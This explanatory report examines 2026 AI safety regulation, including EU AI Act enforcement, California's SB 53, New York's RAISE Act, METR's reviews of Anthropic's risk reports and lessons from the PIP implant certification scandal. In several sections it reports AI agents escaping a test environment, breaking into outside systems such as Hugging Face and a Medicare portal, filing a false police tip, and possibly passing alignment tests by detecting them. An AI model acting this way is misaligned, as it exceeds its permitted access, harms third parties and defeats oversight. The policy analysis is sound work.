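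Finally, the company sends the AI Office a report by the day of release, though the office can allow 15 more business days for the full version if the company is acting in good faith. The report must include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test, and the office can ask for more. Five samples are enough to show what a test was like, but if the model gave dangerous answers 1% of the time, there would be only a 5% chance that the samples included one.

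The code's deadlines for reporting incidents are much more exact than anything it requires of the model itself, and an inspector can check them by comparing dates. A company has to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days of learning that its model was involved. The limit is five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

### What the Commission can do about it

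Article 55 has applied since August 2025, but the Commission could enforce it only from 2 August 2026. Since then, it has been able to demand documents, get access to models to evaluate them, and order developers to reduce risks (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also fine a developer up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. In September, a Commission spokesman said the Commission can also recall a model "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

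These powers fill some of the gaps in the code. A company chooses its own test for biological weapons, but the AI Office can run a different one and reach a different conclusion. Doing so would require staff, and Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the Office's evaluation unit had 36 people.

The AI Office has begun with formal requests for information, the first of which it sent on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They went to more than 30 companies (GRIP's *EU requests leading AI companies to detail security and copyright practices*). Some questions concerned the safety of the most advanced models, and others concerned copyright and transparency (TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026)). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the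 EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains that the Act's powers are meant to escalate from such requests, and that companies can be fined for incomplete or misleading answers. Those fines should be easier to impose than a fine for an unsafe model, because the office can compare an answer with other documents.

Two incidents from the summer are testing how far the law reaches. An OpenAI agent escaped from its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, the AI Office requested more information because it found the documents the companies had volunteered insufficient. It asked about security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor their models.

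Legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies to these incidents. One likely difficulty is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or development before they go on the market, but Article 55 covers risks that arise from "development". If the exclusion takes precedence, a developer's duties may be weakest during testing, which is when the OpenAI agent escaped.

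Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped write the Act, complained that the EU had learned about the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The code's five-day deadline is supposed to prevent this. But the attack became public in July, before the Commission could enforce the underlying duty.

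### California and New York

SB 53 grew out of companies' existing practice of publishing safety frameworks, which are plans for managing catastrophic risks. Twelve AI companies published them after a summit in Seoul in 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that new laws increasingly use these frameworks to hold companies accountable, and examines what each one commits its company to do.

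SB 53 now requires large developers in California to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what they do about the risk, how they use outside assessors and how they protect unreleased models from theft. When they release a new model, they must publish a summary of its risk assessments. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from using models inside the company, normally every three months, so SB 53 is clearer than the EU Act about models that aren't on sale.

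Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to California, or 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours. California defines a critical incident narrowly. A model that broke into another company's computers without injuring anyone might not count, unless it also deceived its developer in a way that revealed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The EU code would treat a serious breach of this kind as reportable.

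Federal action could still override either state law. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a provision in a budget bill that would have barred enforcement of state AI laws. That December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so overriding SB 53 would take a court ruling or an act of Congress.

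### Enforcing a promise instead of an outcome

The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 contained an outcome rule that prohibited a large developer from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments removed the prohibition and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones.

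California's SB 53, for example, requires large developers to "write, implement, comply with" and publish their frameworks. The state's attorney general can sue developers that break their own frameworks.

Enforcing the promises in companies' own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. Suppose one company's framework promises a study with 300 people and a review by an outside laboratory before every major release, while another's describes a short quiz that its own staff will write and mark. If the first company runs its study with only 200 people, it has broken the law. The second complies by giving the quiz, even though it knows much less about its model.

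A company can only take this so far, because its framework has to cover the listed subjects, and customers, journalists and competitors can all read it. If the company makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. It also can't make materially false or misleading statements about how well it follows the framework, unless it makes them in good faith. But SB 53 doesn't set a minimum standard for the tests, which is its biggest difference from the EU's rules. The EU's AI Office can argue that a company's test or tier isn't adequate, while California's attorney general mostly has to accept what the company promised.

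When a state enforces a developer's promise, it can prove a violation before anyone gets hurt. It can show that the first company broke its framework by counting the people in the study. To enforce New York's original prohibition, the state would have had to show that a model's risk was unreasonable, and even a long test without failures proves little about rare disasters, as the earlier section on testing explains. Developers can also plan more easily to meet a published promise than to avoid "unreasonable" risk.

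Unlike the amended law, the original prohibition would have applied to a company that made weak promises and kept them. A company that fully follows its framework doesn't violate SB 53 by causing a catastrophe, although victims could sue it under ordinary liability law.

Low fines are another weakness. A company that promised the $40 million check from the earlier example and then skipped it would risk a fine of only $1 million per violation. Skipping the check would save money even if the company were certain to be fined, unless a court counted more than 40 violations. Such a company may worry more about bad publicity than about the fine.

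Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reports that Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill in the US Senate in September 2026 with larger penalties. It would create an AI Safety Board within the Department of Commerce and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. At that rate, skipping the $40 million check would stop being profitable after 160 days. Like the liability bills described earlier, the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027.

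### The delayed rules for high-risk systems

The EU AI Act also regulates "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or controls a safety function in a medical device. For these systems, lawmakers set outcomes and expected others to supply the checks later.

Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness. For software that ranks applicants, accuracy might mean agreeing with experienced recruiters or predicting who will do well in the job. Software that is right 90% of the time overall might be right much less often about applicants with foreign degrees. The Act doesn't specify which measure of accuracy to use or how high the score must be. Harmonised standards were meant to supply these details, and the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to deliver them by April 2025.

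They weren't ready, so outside researchers proposed their own ways of checking systems. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) breaks the Act's requirements into parts and matches each part with ways of checking it. For robustness and accuracy, it lists seven methods. Five are tests, such as putting a system under extreme loads or having people attack it. The other two check that safeguards exist, such as a way to hand control to a human.

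The list is useful to an engineer who doesn't know where to start, but it mostly describes how to test a system, not what result is good enough. One test examines whether a system's confidence matches its performance. Answers it gives with 90% confidence, for example, should be right about 90% of the time. The reviewer is told to check whether the two are "appropriately aligned", which is vague in the same way as "appropriate" in Article 15.

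In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of those rules were due to apply. The law firm Cooley lists the old and new dates.

| Rules for | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
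| High-risk AI built into regulated products, such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation's preamble gives two main reasons for the delay. Standards and other guidance were late, and so was the setting up of the national authorities that would enforce the rules. According to the preamble, keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs by more than the benefits justified. Cooley calls the late standards the primary reason for delaying the rules on stand-alone systems.

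The Commission originally wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it had confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. Parliament and the member states' governments preferred fixed dates. Companies can now plan for a known date, but the rules could again take effect before the standards are ready.

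Missing standards only partly explain the delay. Member states were supposed to name their contact points for enforcement by August 2025, but a European Parliament briefing found that only eight had told the Commission about theirs by March 2026. Standards alone wouldn't have helped much in a country with nobody to enforce them. The delay was also part of a wider effort to reduce the burden of regulation. The law that introduced the delay also weakened a duty to train staff about AI, which had little to do with missing standards.

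The EU postponed the high-risk rules but not the general-purpose rules, although neither had a harmonised standard. Developers of general-purpose models had the code of practice instead, and a single regulator, the Commission, was ready to enforce the rules. This suggests that the EU can start enforcing a vague requirement without a formal standard if companies have some agreed way to show compliance. The comparison is imperfect because only a few large companies develop the most capable models, while the high-risk rules affect many more firms in very different industries, and most of those firms can't afford to invent their own tests.

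The same regulation that postponed these rules also added an outcome rule, which bans AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers general image generators if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the company lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. It has applied since 2 December 2026, and its start date did not depend on a harmonised standard.

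"Reasonable and adequate" is no more exact than "appropriate", but this outcome is much easier to check. A tester who gets a system to produce a prohibited image can usually recognise it and repeat the request to see if it works again. The preamble also allows for legitimate testing for abuse material, which could otherwise be a crime. The company and the regulator may still argue about whether the safeguards were adequate, but they can start from a specific failure, whereas with the hiring software they would first have to agree on what counts as a failure.

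## Have those laws changed what AI developers do?

Since the new laws took effect, developers have delayed releases, added tests, strengthened safeguards and reported incidents, but they usually had reasons besides the laws.

The timing makes those reasons hard to separate. The Commission could enforce the EU's duties from 2 August 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had reported that its models had gained access to real computer systems without permission, and OpenAI's attack on Hugging Face had also just become public. In November, Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. A developer that improved its security that autumn may have been thinking of regulators, customers, investors or the people whose systems its models had broken into.

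Developers mostly say they made the changes because of the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes changes the company made in the following month. It attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to the models' motivated reasoning and willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task. It is plausible that the incidents prompted the changes, but a company that had improved its security to avoid a fine would be unlikely to say so.

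The laws also copied what some developers were already doing. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from the company's models was very low but not negligible. It was published two months before SB 53 took effect, as practice for duties Anthropic might later have under its own policy. In a reply to critics reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the company argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. A company that wanted the law would probably have done much of what the law requires without it.

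The evidence would be more persuasive if a developer that had resisted a safeguard adopted it when a law took effect, while similar developers not covered by the law did not. Nobody seems to have found such a clear comparison.

### Signing the EU code

One company did change course around the time the EU's duties began. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, released its model Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. At the end of that month it signed the safety chapter of the EU code, and in August it published a report on Grok 4. But researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly criticised xAI in July for the missing report, so embarrassment may explain the change just as well as the law does.

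The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, graded the main developers in July and December 2025, just before and a few months after the EU's duties took effect. For its AI Safety Index, the institute gave a panel of outside experts evidence on more than 30 indicators in areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing.

| Company | Signed the code? | July 2025 | December 2025 |
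|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | Yes | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | Yes | C− | C |
| xAI | Safety chapter only | D | D |
| Meta | No | D | D |

The companies that signed the whole code did better than Meta, but they were already ahead in July. Two of them improved by one step, which might reflect better practices or small changes in the indicators and the panel. xAI and Meta kept the same grade, although only xAI had signed the safety chapter. Because Article 55 also binds Meta, the table compares different ways of complying with one law rather than companies with and without a legal duty.

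Signing is also a poor guide to whether a company accepts outside scrutiny. In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, ran a pilot study of the risk that AI agents inside a company could start operating outside its control. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI took part, and so did Meta. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that none of the four kept anything important to the report's conclusions out of the published version, except where noted.

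*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve safety frameworks in 2025 on criteria drawn largely from other dangerous industries. The scores were low, ranging from 8% to 35%. They provide a useful baseline, but someone would have to repeat the evaluation to find out whether SB 53 raised the scores.

### A second framework for the regulator

The one clear change SB 53 made at Anthropic was a new document, a "frontier compliance framework", which the company wrote to comply with the law. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Policy, its voluntary plan for managing the risks of more capable models.

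Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, included this in a list of criticisms of Anthropic that Mowshowitz reproduces. Calvin calls the new framework a weaker alternative and objects that it has no binding provisions on how Anthropic uses models internally. Amodei replied that the company needed the flexibility.

Both could be right. Anthropic keeps its more ambitious promises out of the document that California enforces, which limits what the state can hold it to. So even a company that supported SB 53 seems to have responded to the law's incentive to promise less. But Anthropic may have kept its voluntary promises just as strictly as before, in which case the second document would have done the public little harm.

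### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026, Anthropic published its second full risk report, which runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, notes that the company raised its risk rating for misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low". Anthropic also disclosed that for eleven months it had overlooked a gap in its filters for chemical and biological misuse.

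In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic disclosed a lot in its report that it didn't have to. Mowshowitz lists some of the awkward disclosures, including a case where unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources while nobody was monitoring them.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) builds its case from a series of claims. It argues that:

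- the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they are hiding;
- the misalignment Anthropic knows about is unlikely to do much harm;
- severe misalignment that it doesn't know about, and that affects everything a model does, is very unlikely;
- if a model did try to cause a catastrophe, monitoring and other safeguards would probably, or at least quite possibly, stop it.

Several of these claims rest on more than one kind of evidence, such as experience with earlier models and tests of the current ones. A second kind of evidence helps only if it doesn't fail in all the same cases as the first. Two checks that each miss a dangerous model one time in ten will both miss it one time in a hundred if their errors are unrelated. But the second check adds nothing if both miss the model for the same reason, perhaps because it detects that someone is testing it. Anthropic lists that possibility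 among the report's limitations.

METR published its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) on 20 October. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk from its models as of July was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because Anthropic's alignment training or safeguards would have prevented one. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that the methods behind it would detect a higher risk.

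The difference matters because a model that can't carry out a complicated plan isn't very dangerous even if it is badly misaligned, but that reassurance weakens as models become more capable. If the reassurance had come from good safeguards, Anthropic could have cited them again for the next model, at least until models learned to get around them.

In 2026, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) explains that METR had more access for the pilot, when it saw drafts with and without redactions, sent the company written questions and interviewed staff. Still, the internal version in 2026 included some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker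 than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could also have vetoed the review or removed any part of it. It did neither, and the reviewers say they made only minor changes after the company's comments and kept all their conclusions. But because Anthropic could have blocked a harsher review, readers can't learn much from the absence of one.

METR had reached similar conclusions before. METR (2026) agreed that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the model's first weeks in use had passed without a major incident, but found several of the supporting claims weak. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Much of the evidence was a staff survey, and METR objected to its small sample, its wording and the way Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it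 would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had seen only this evidence. It agreed because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of the model automating an important field, suggested the model couldn't do it.

| METR's review | Anthropic's rating | METR's view of the risk | METR's view of the case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Very low | Very low | Several claims weak |
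| May 2026: automated research | Very low | Very low | Evidence inadequate |
| October 2026: misalignment | Low | Low, as a best guess | Far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment |
| November 2026: automated research | Low | Low | Models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold |

Anthropic may have reached the right answer every time. But a developer that assesses itself under a broad duty can reach the right answer with a poor argument, and nobody will find out that the argument was poor until it leads to a wrong answer. The EU's AI Office could in principle reject a weak argument, but California mostly can't.

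The last row comes from a review with much better access. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic linked this to a promise it had made in September and to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Both commitments are voluntary, although a pledge to the White House involves some government pressure.

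With the new access, METR came to disagree with Anthropic about whether the company's July models had already passed the level at which its own policy calls for an early warning. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that they had. The public can't easily judge who is right. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was still able to disclose the removal and publish its overall conclusions.

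More access may not be enough. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing because companies don't yet make standardised claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. A model may also score well on alignment tests because its training taught it to pass them, and an auditor with an employee's access would still need a way to distinguish such a model from an aligned one.

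### Who had to report the incidents?

On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI research model got into a restricted portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI told the government agency responsible on 10 September, 84 days later, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached any individual's records. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable" and complained about the delay. Emails and texts in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) suggest there were delays inside the Australian government too.

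No law seems to have clearly required OpenAI to tell Australia sooner. The breach probably fell outside California's narrow definition of a critical incident, and because this was a research model, it's unclear whether the EU's five-day deadline applied. New York's law wasn't in force. Australia's data breach law generally requires the organisation that holds the personal information to notify, not whoever broke in. Even if the Californian or EU deadline had applied, OpenAI would have had to report to authorities there, not to the Australian government.

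The earlier attack on Hugging Face had exposed the same gap in California, where SB 53 didn't cover it. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the law, considers the omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but after the attack it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The hack prompted this change of position, not the law.

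Gaps like this matter more because collecting evidence is a large part of SB 53's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report by Scott Singer and colleagues, describes the law as a way to learn about AI risks before legislating further, and concludes that California still has to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Illinois has since passed a law with similar reporting duties, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

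In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police marked the tip as spam, so it probably did little damage, but according to Fortune, they called Anthropic's two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the case publicly on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. Neither the Californian nor the European reporting deadline seems to have applied, since nobody was hurt and a false tip isn't a serious cybersecurity breach.

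A stricter deadline might not have helped much, because part of the delay came before Anthropic knew what had happened. California's 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers an incident, so a developer that rarely searches its records will have less to report than one that searches them carefully, even though both comply with the law.

Anthropic's other incidents show that what a developer finds depends on how thoroughly it searches. In July the company used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests and found three cases in which a model had broken into a real system. In August, while gathering material for METR, Anthropic noticed that the search had missed a set of transcripts, and it found a fourth break-in, by an early version of Opus 4.6 in January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious,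 and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) gives these figures and states that the company has notified everyone affected.

So the fourth victim found out because Anthropic had agreed to an outside review, which SB 53 didn't require. The delay also weakens some earlier reassurance. METR gave weight to Opus 4.6's first weeks without a major incident, but by then an early version had already broken into a real system without anyone noticing. That happened in a test rather than in ordinary use, but a lack of known incidents is less reassuring when people aren't looking in the right places.

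### Promises to pause, and pauses

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to commit the company to stop training or releasing more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready. In February 2026, with SB 53 already in force, a new version dropped the commitments to slow down or stop even if other developers didn't. Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace. Amodei has since defended both this change and the separate compliance framework as necessary for flexibility.

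This argument has some merit. A company that pauses alone gives up a great deal and may achieve little if its rivals carry on. But a promise that the company can drop when keeping it becomes expensive gives outsiders very little assurance, and that is when they need it most. SB 53 doesn't solve this problem, since companies can revise even the frameworks it enforces.

Developers have slowed down anyway. Cotra notes that after the summer's incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also paused general releases of new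 frontier models until its misuse filters improve, and it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

An effective law should influence decisions like these, and Anthropic may have considered the EU's rules on holding back risky models. But no regulator had ordered a delay, and a company about to start a very expensive training run has its own reasons to protect the result from theft.

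The delay may not achieve much by itself. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group, estimated in December that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research in the meantime, and its competitors haven't agreed to wait. Anthropic can start training in January whether or not the security work is finished, since it set the date itself and no outside body has to approve the run.

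## If checks must be prescribed, who should write them and how strict should they be?

Suppose lawmakers want chatbots to respond safely to users who are thinking about suicide, and don't trust companies to work out the checks for themselves. They have four main options:

- **A fixed test written by the regulator.** The regulator sends each chatbot 1,000 messages from imaginary users. The chatbot passes if at least 990 of its replies give the number of a crisis line.
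- **A risk plan written by the company.** The company lists the ways its chatbot could harm a suicidal user, decides what to do about each one and keeps records. Inspectors read the plan and check that staff follow it.
- **A safety argument.** The company has to convince the regulator's experts that the chatbot is safe enough, and can't release it until they agree. Engineers call such an argument a safety case.
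- **Third-party approval or audit.** An outside body examines the chatbot or the company and decides whether it meets a standard.

| Design | Strongest case | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed test | A system with one job and an obvious way to fail, such as a car's brakes | Builders pass the test and defeat its purpose |
| Risk plan | An industry too varied for one test, such as food processing | The plan becomes paperwork |
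| Safety argument | A few complicated installations and an expert regulator, such as oil platforms | People argue for a conclusion they already believe |
| Third-party approval or audit | An agreed standard, but too few government inspectors | The auditor depends on the builder for business |

A fixed test is cheap to run and gives every company the same target. But testing a chatbot with 1,000 single messages can't show whether its safeguards hold up in a long conversation. A company could also pass by training its chatbot only to recite the number, much as diesel manufacturers kept emissions low mainly under test conditions.

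When regulators require safety arguments, builders do more of the work. Britain adopted this approach for offshore oil and gas after an explosion on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. An operator has to identify its platform's major hazards and show how it controls them, and it can't operate until the regulator accepts its argument. This approach suits platforms because each one is different and there are few enough for experts to study individually.

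A safety case can fail badly when nobody really doubts its conclusion. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, which an independent adviser had approved. In 2009 an official review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing it had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for more than 30 years. They treated the safety case as paperwork and missed the danger.

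### Broad principles first

For the most capable AI systems, Schuett and colleagues would begin with broad duties, such as reducing risks "to an acceptable level", and make them more specific as knowledge improves. They want developers to face oversight in the meantime. Developers might have to submit a safety case before each release, some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices, and independent bodies would test the models and check that companies follow their own policies. A few requirements could be exact from the start, such as the categories of information that developers must report.

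This advice depends on seven assumptions, which Schuett and colleagues made in 2024.

| Assumption | Conditions in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Still true. Models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking skills |
| Many safety practices are new | Mostly true. METR wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk |
| Developers are best placed to improve those practices | Mostly true, though METR and the UK AI Security Institute also develop tests |
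| Developers' incentives differ from the public interest | Still true. Delay is expensive, and most of the harm would fall on other people |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Partly true. The European Commission can now demand information, but has few people to evaluate it |
| Regulators can judge a company's practices better than they can write detailed rules | Doubtful |
| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | True of the largest companies, less clear for smaller ones |

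The doubtful assumption matters most, because the approach relies on somebody being able to reject a bad safety argument. Schuett and colleagues think that assessing a practice is much easier than specifying one, and that regulators can ask outside experts for help. But Anthropic's August risk report runs to 186 pages, and METR, which specialises in this work, did not conclude that the company's models had plausibly crossed an early warning threshold until it had access similar to an employee's. A regulator with less access might accept the company's view.

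A regulator that can't recognise a good safety argument probably can't write a good test either, so this problem doesn't make detailed rules the better choice. The paper also recommends building up regulators' expertise urgently, and its other recommendations depend on that.

Schuett and colleagues would prefer detailed rules if good safety measures existed and lawmakers could put them into words, if people outside the developers could improve on those measures, and if legal certainty were a main aim. They also point out that American nuclear regulation started with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and later became more principle-based. So a country can start with detailed rules, but it needs experts to write them.

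### Leashes and tick-boxes

Coglianese and Crum, in *Leashes, not guardrails*, object to the popular idea that AI needs "guardrails". A guardrail keeps cars on a road that somebody has already mapped, but AI systems have too many uses, and change too quickly, for a regulator to map them all. For example, if a rule banned developers from using race as a variable, a model could still discriminate by using postcodes, and the ban might make it harder for the developer to find and correct the problem.

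Coglianese and Crum prefer a "leash", their term for a management-based rule. Developers would have to describe their system's purpose, identify how it could fail, test it, fix the problems they find and keep monitoring it after release. An outsider might review the plan. In 2018 a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing a dark road in Arizona. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but didn't classify her consistently. Coglianese and Crum suggest that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night.

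They accept some fixed requirements. A car's automatic brakes can take the same test as any other brakes, and a law could require chatbots to give crisis line details to anyone who asks how to harm themselves. They regard such rules as additions to a risk plan, because a list of known problems won't cover new ones.

There is some evidence that plans reduce harm. Coglianese and Crum cite two studies. Lori Bennear found less toxic pollution in American states that required factories to plan how to prevent it, and Travis Minor and Matt Parrett found fewer illnesses after the government required juice makers to plan for food safety. These results are encouraging, but a juice maker already knows which bacteria to worry about and how to kill them, while an AI developer may have to discover both the danger and the remedy.

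Coglianese and Crum also warn that companies can comply without serious effort, and so want regulators or other outsiders to audit the plans. Reed and colleagues raise a deeper objection to the EU's AI Act. A regulator can confirm that a company ran its tests, completed its documents and reported its incidents without judging whether any of this was done well. Even full compliance makes AI safer only if lawmakers correctly predicted which procedures would prevent harm.

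This seems right about a regulator that only checks for documents. It applies less to the EU's code of practice, under which the AI Office can reject a weak test or risk threshold. But the AI Office needs enough experts to use that power, and checking that a document exists is much quicker than judging what it says.

Reed and colleagues propose that reviewers see logs and test results while a system is running, and possibly have the power to suspend it. Since people can't read that much material, AI systems would do most of the supervision. This could catch problems much earlier than an annual report would, but a supervisor built on the same model as the system it monitors might miss the same problems that system misses.

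They also propose a standard for judging AI systems when there is no agreed measurement: a system should perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. A human employee who broke into a government website to finish a routine task would clearly fall short. The standard works less well before release, because somebody still has to predict what the system will do.

### The certifier that never examined an implant

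Third parties can supply expertise that a regulator lacks, but Europe's breast implant scandal shows how little a check can involve and still be lawful. In 2010 the French authorities found that the manufacturer Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) had been filling implants with industrial silicone instead of an approved medical type. EU law had required PIP to hire a "notified body", a private certifier approved by a government, and PIP had chosen the German company TÜV Rheinland.

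TÜV Rheinland was supposed to assess the implant's design and PIP's quality system, the procedures meant to make every implant match that design. Between 1998 and 2008 it visited PIP eight times and announced every visit. It never inspected the business records or ordered an examination of the implants. PIP's founder later told police that he had ordered staff to hide the truth from the certifier.

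Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown the certifier that PIP wasn't using an approved type of silicone. A German court asked the EU's top court what the certifier should have done. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) distinguishes several duties:

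- A certifier must examine the design file, inspect the manufacturer's premises and carry out further inspections periodically.
- It has no general duty to make surprise visits, examine devices or read business records, although the law lets it do all three.
- It must be alert. If evidence suggests that a device may break the rules, it must take all the steps necessary to find out whether the certificate should stand.

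The court also held that certifiers' role is to protect patients, but left each country to decide when patients can sue them, according to its press summary, *Judgment in Case C-219/15 Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017).

A duty to act on evidence helps when a doctor reports a burst implant or an employee sends the certifier an invoice. But it gives the certifier little reason to look for evidence, and may even make looking risky, since finding a suspicious invoice would oblige it to investigate a paying customer. Manufacturers sometimes avoid testing their own products for a similar reason.

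Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim later in 2017. French appeal courts reached "very different decisions" (TÜV Rheinland, *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case*, 2023). One ordered the certifier to pay 13 victims an average of €16,555 each (Reuters, *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims*, 2023). In 2024 France's highest civil court held that the certifier could be liable if it should have made inspections, either by surprise or in response to the facts, that could have revealed the defect (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025, in *Product Liability and Safety 2025*).

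PIP went into liquidation in 2010. TÜV Rheinland denied responsibility, and its lawyer suggested that victims were making it a scapegoat because it could pay (Euronews (2021)). There is some truth in this, since PIP committed the fraud. But if certifiers never have to pay damages for missing fraud, they have less reason to spend money looking for it.

### Making a check harder to game

One obvious remedy is to stop announcing inspections. Suppose a factory cheats for ten years, and its staff usually have time to hide the evidence before an announced visit, so that each announced visit has a 5% chance of exposing the fraud and each surprise visit has a 50% chance. (These figures are invented.) Two surprise visits would then have a 75% chance of exposing the fraud, compared with 34% for eight announced visits.

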